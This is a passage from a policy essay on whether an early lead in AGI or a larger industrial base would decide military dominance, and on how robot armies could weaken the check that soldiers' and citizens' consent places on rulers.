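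Turning a larger economy into a stronger army also takes time. *Engines of Power* (2023) finds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which affect many kinds of work at once, change armies late and often indirectly, through gains in the wider economy. It also finds that they favour armies connected to a strong industrial base in that technology. Navies still have to design ships and train crews, and commanders have to learn how to use new machines. AI might shorten the design and training, but it would be harder to find out in peacetime whether new tactics work against an enemy who adapts.

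Horowitz offers another reason to doubt that being first would be decisive. He argues that first movers gain most from weapons that are expensive, complicated and purely military, such as stealth aircraft, because rivals can't buy the parts or learn from civilian industry. Cheap drones are the opposite. If military robots mostly use commercial motors, cameras and software, a lead in inventing them won't last long, and the ability to make and use them in large numbers will matter more.

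### A lead in industry against a lead in AI

If production limits growth more than intelligence does, the country that first develops AGI might not become the strongest military power. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power.

Suppose one country gets AGI two years before its rival but has only a third of the rival's industrial base. If its economy doubles every year from the start, it will produce a third more than its rival by the time the rival gets AGI. If it doubles every 2.2 years, it will produce only about 63% as much, and the rival will stay ahead if both then grow equally fast.

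The rival could widen its lead by investing more. Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries might sustain higher saving rates than democracies. In Binder's example, a country doubled its relative output within about two years by reinvesting everything instead of half. But authoritarian governments also waste investment, and a government that neglected consumption for long might lose support. Forethought expects power to be spread more widely if progress depends on industry than if it depends only on software, because many countries would own an essential part of the supply chain.

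American policy documents tend to start with AI itself. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could make some countries pull far ahead of others, as the Industrial Revolution did, and compares them by investment, performance and adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that the countries with the best models may not gain the most, since labour markets, public finances and financial markets also matter. Neither gives much weight to which countries make gearboxes, though this could matter more once robots can do most physical work.

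The AI leader could stay ahead by refusing to share its models, using them to design better factories, or letting allies with more industry do the manufacturing. Its lead would also last longer if robots needed the most advanced chips, which China still can't make in large numbers. An industrial state is therefore most likely to overtake the leader if good AI spreads within a year or two and the best AI adds little to what factories can produce. If AI research keeps accelerating, a two-year lead in software could be worth far more than having more factories.

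### Armies that need fewer people

Robots could also change the balance of power between governments and their own citizens. Binder argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them, and this applies to soldiers as well as to workers and taxpayers. With automated factories and weapons, a small state could field more firepower than a much more populous one, and its government would need few people to build or use it.

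A human army limits a ruler because soldiers can refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A ruler who needs 100,000 soldiers to control a capital has to worry about how many would obey. If each person could supervise 100 armed robots, the ruler would need the loyalty of only 1,000 people, and could select them far more carefully and watch them more closely. In an interview for ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson warns that advanced AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree.

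In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Horowitz says that autocracies have a greater incentive to use AI to cut their people out because they don't trust them. He is confident that the United States will always keep a person responsible for the use of force. That would preserve legal accountability, but not the older check of needing many people to agree.

Losing this check wouldn't automatically turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth because it had strong courts, parties and elections before it found oil. Rulers would also still need people to write the software, maintain the robots and run the power grid. That group is large today. Even the Ukrainian ground robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days needed people to steer, repair and rearm it. The check would weaken gradually as robots took over those jobs. A police force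 might lose its dependence on people sooner than an army, because unarmed crowds don't jam radio links or shoot down drones.
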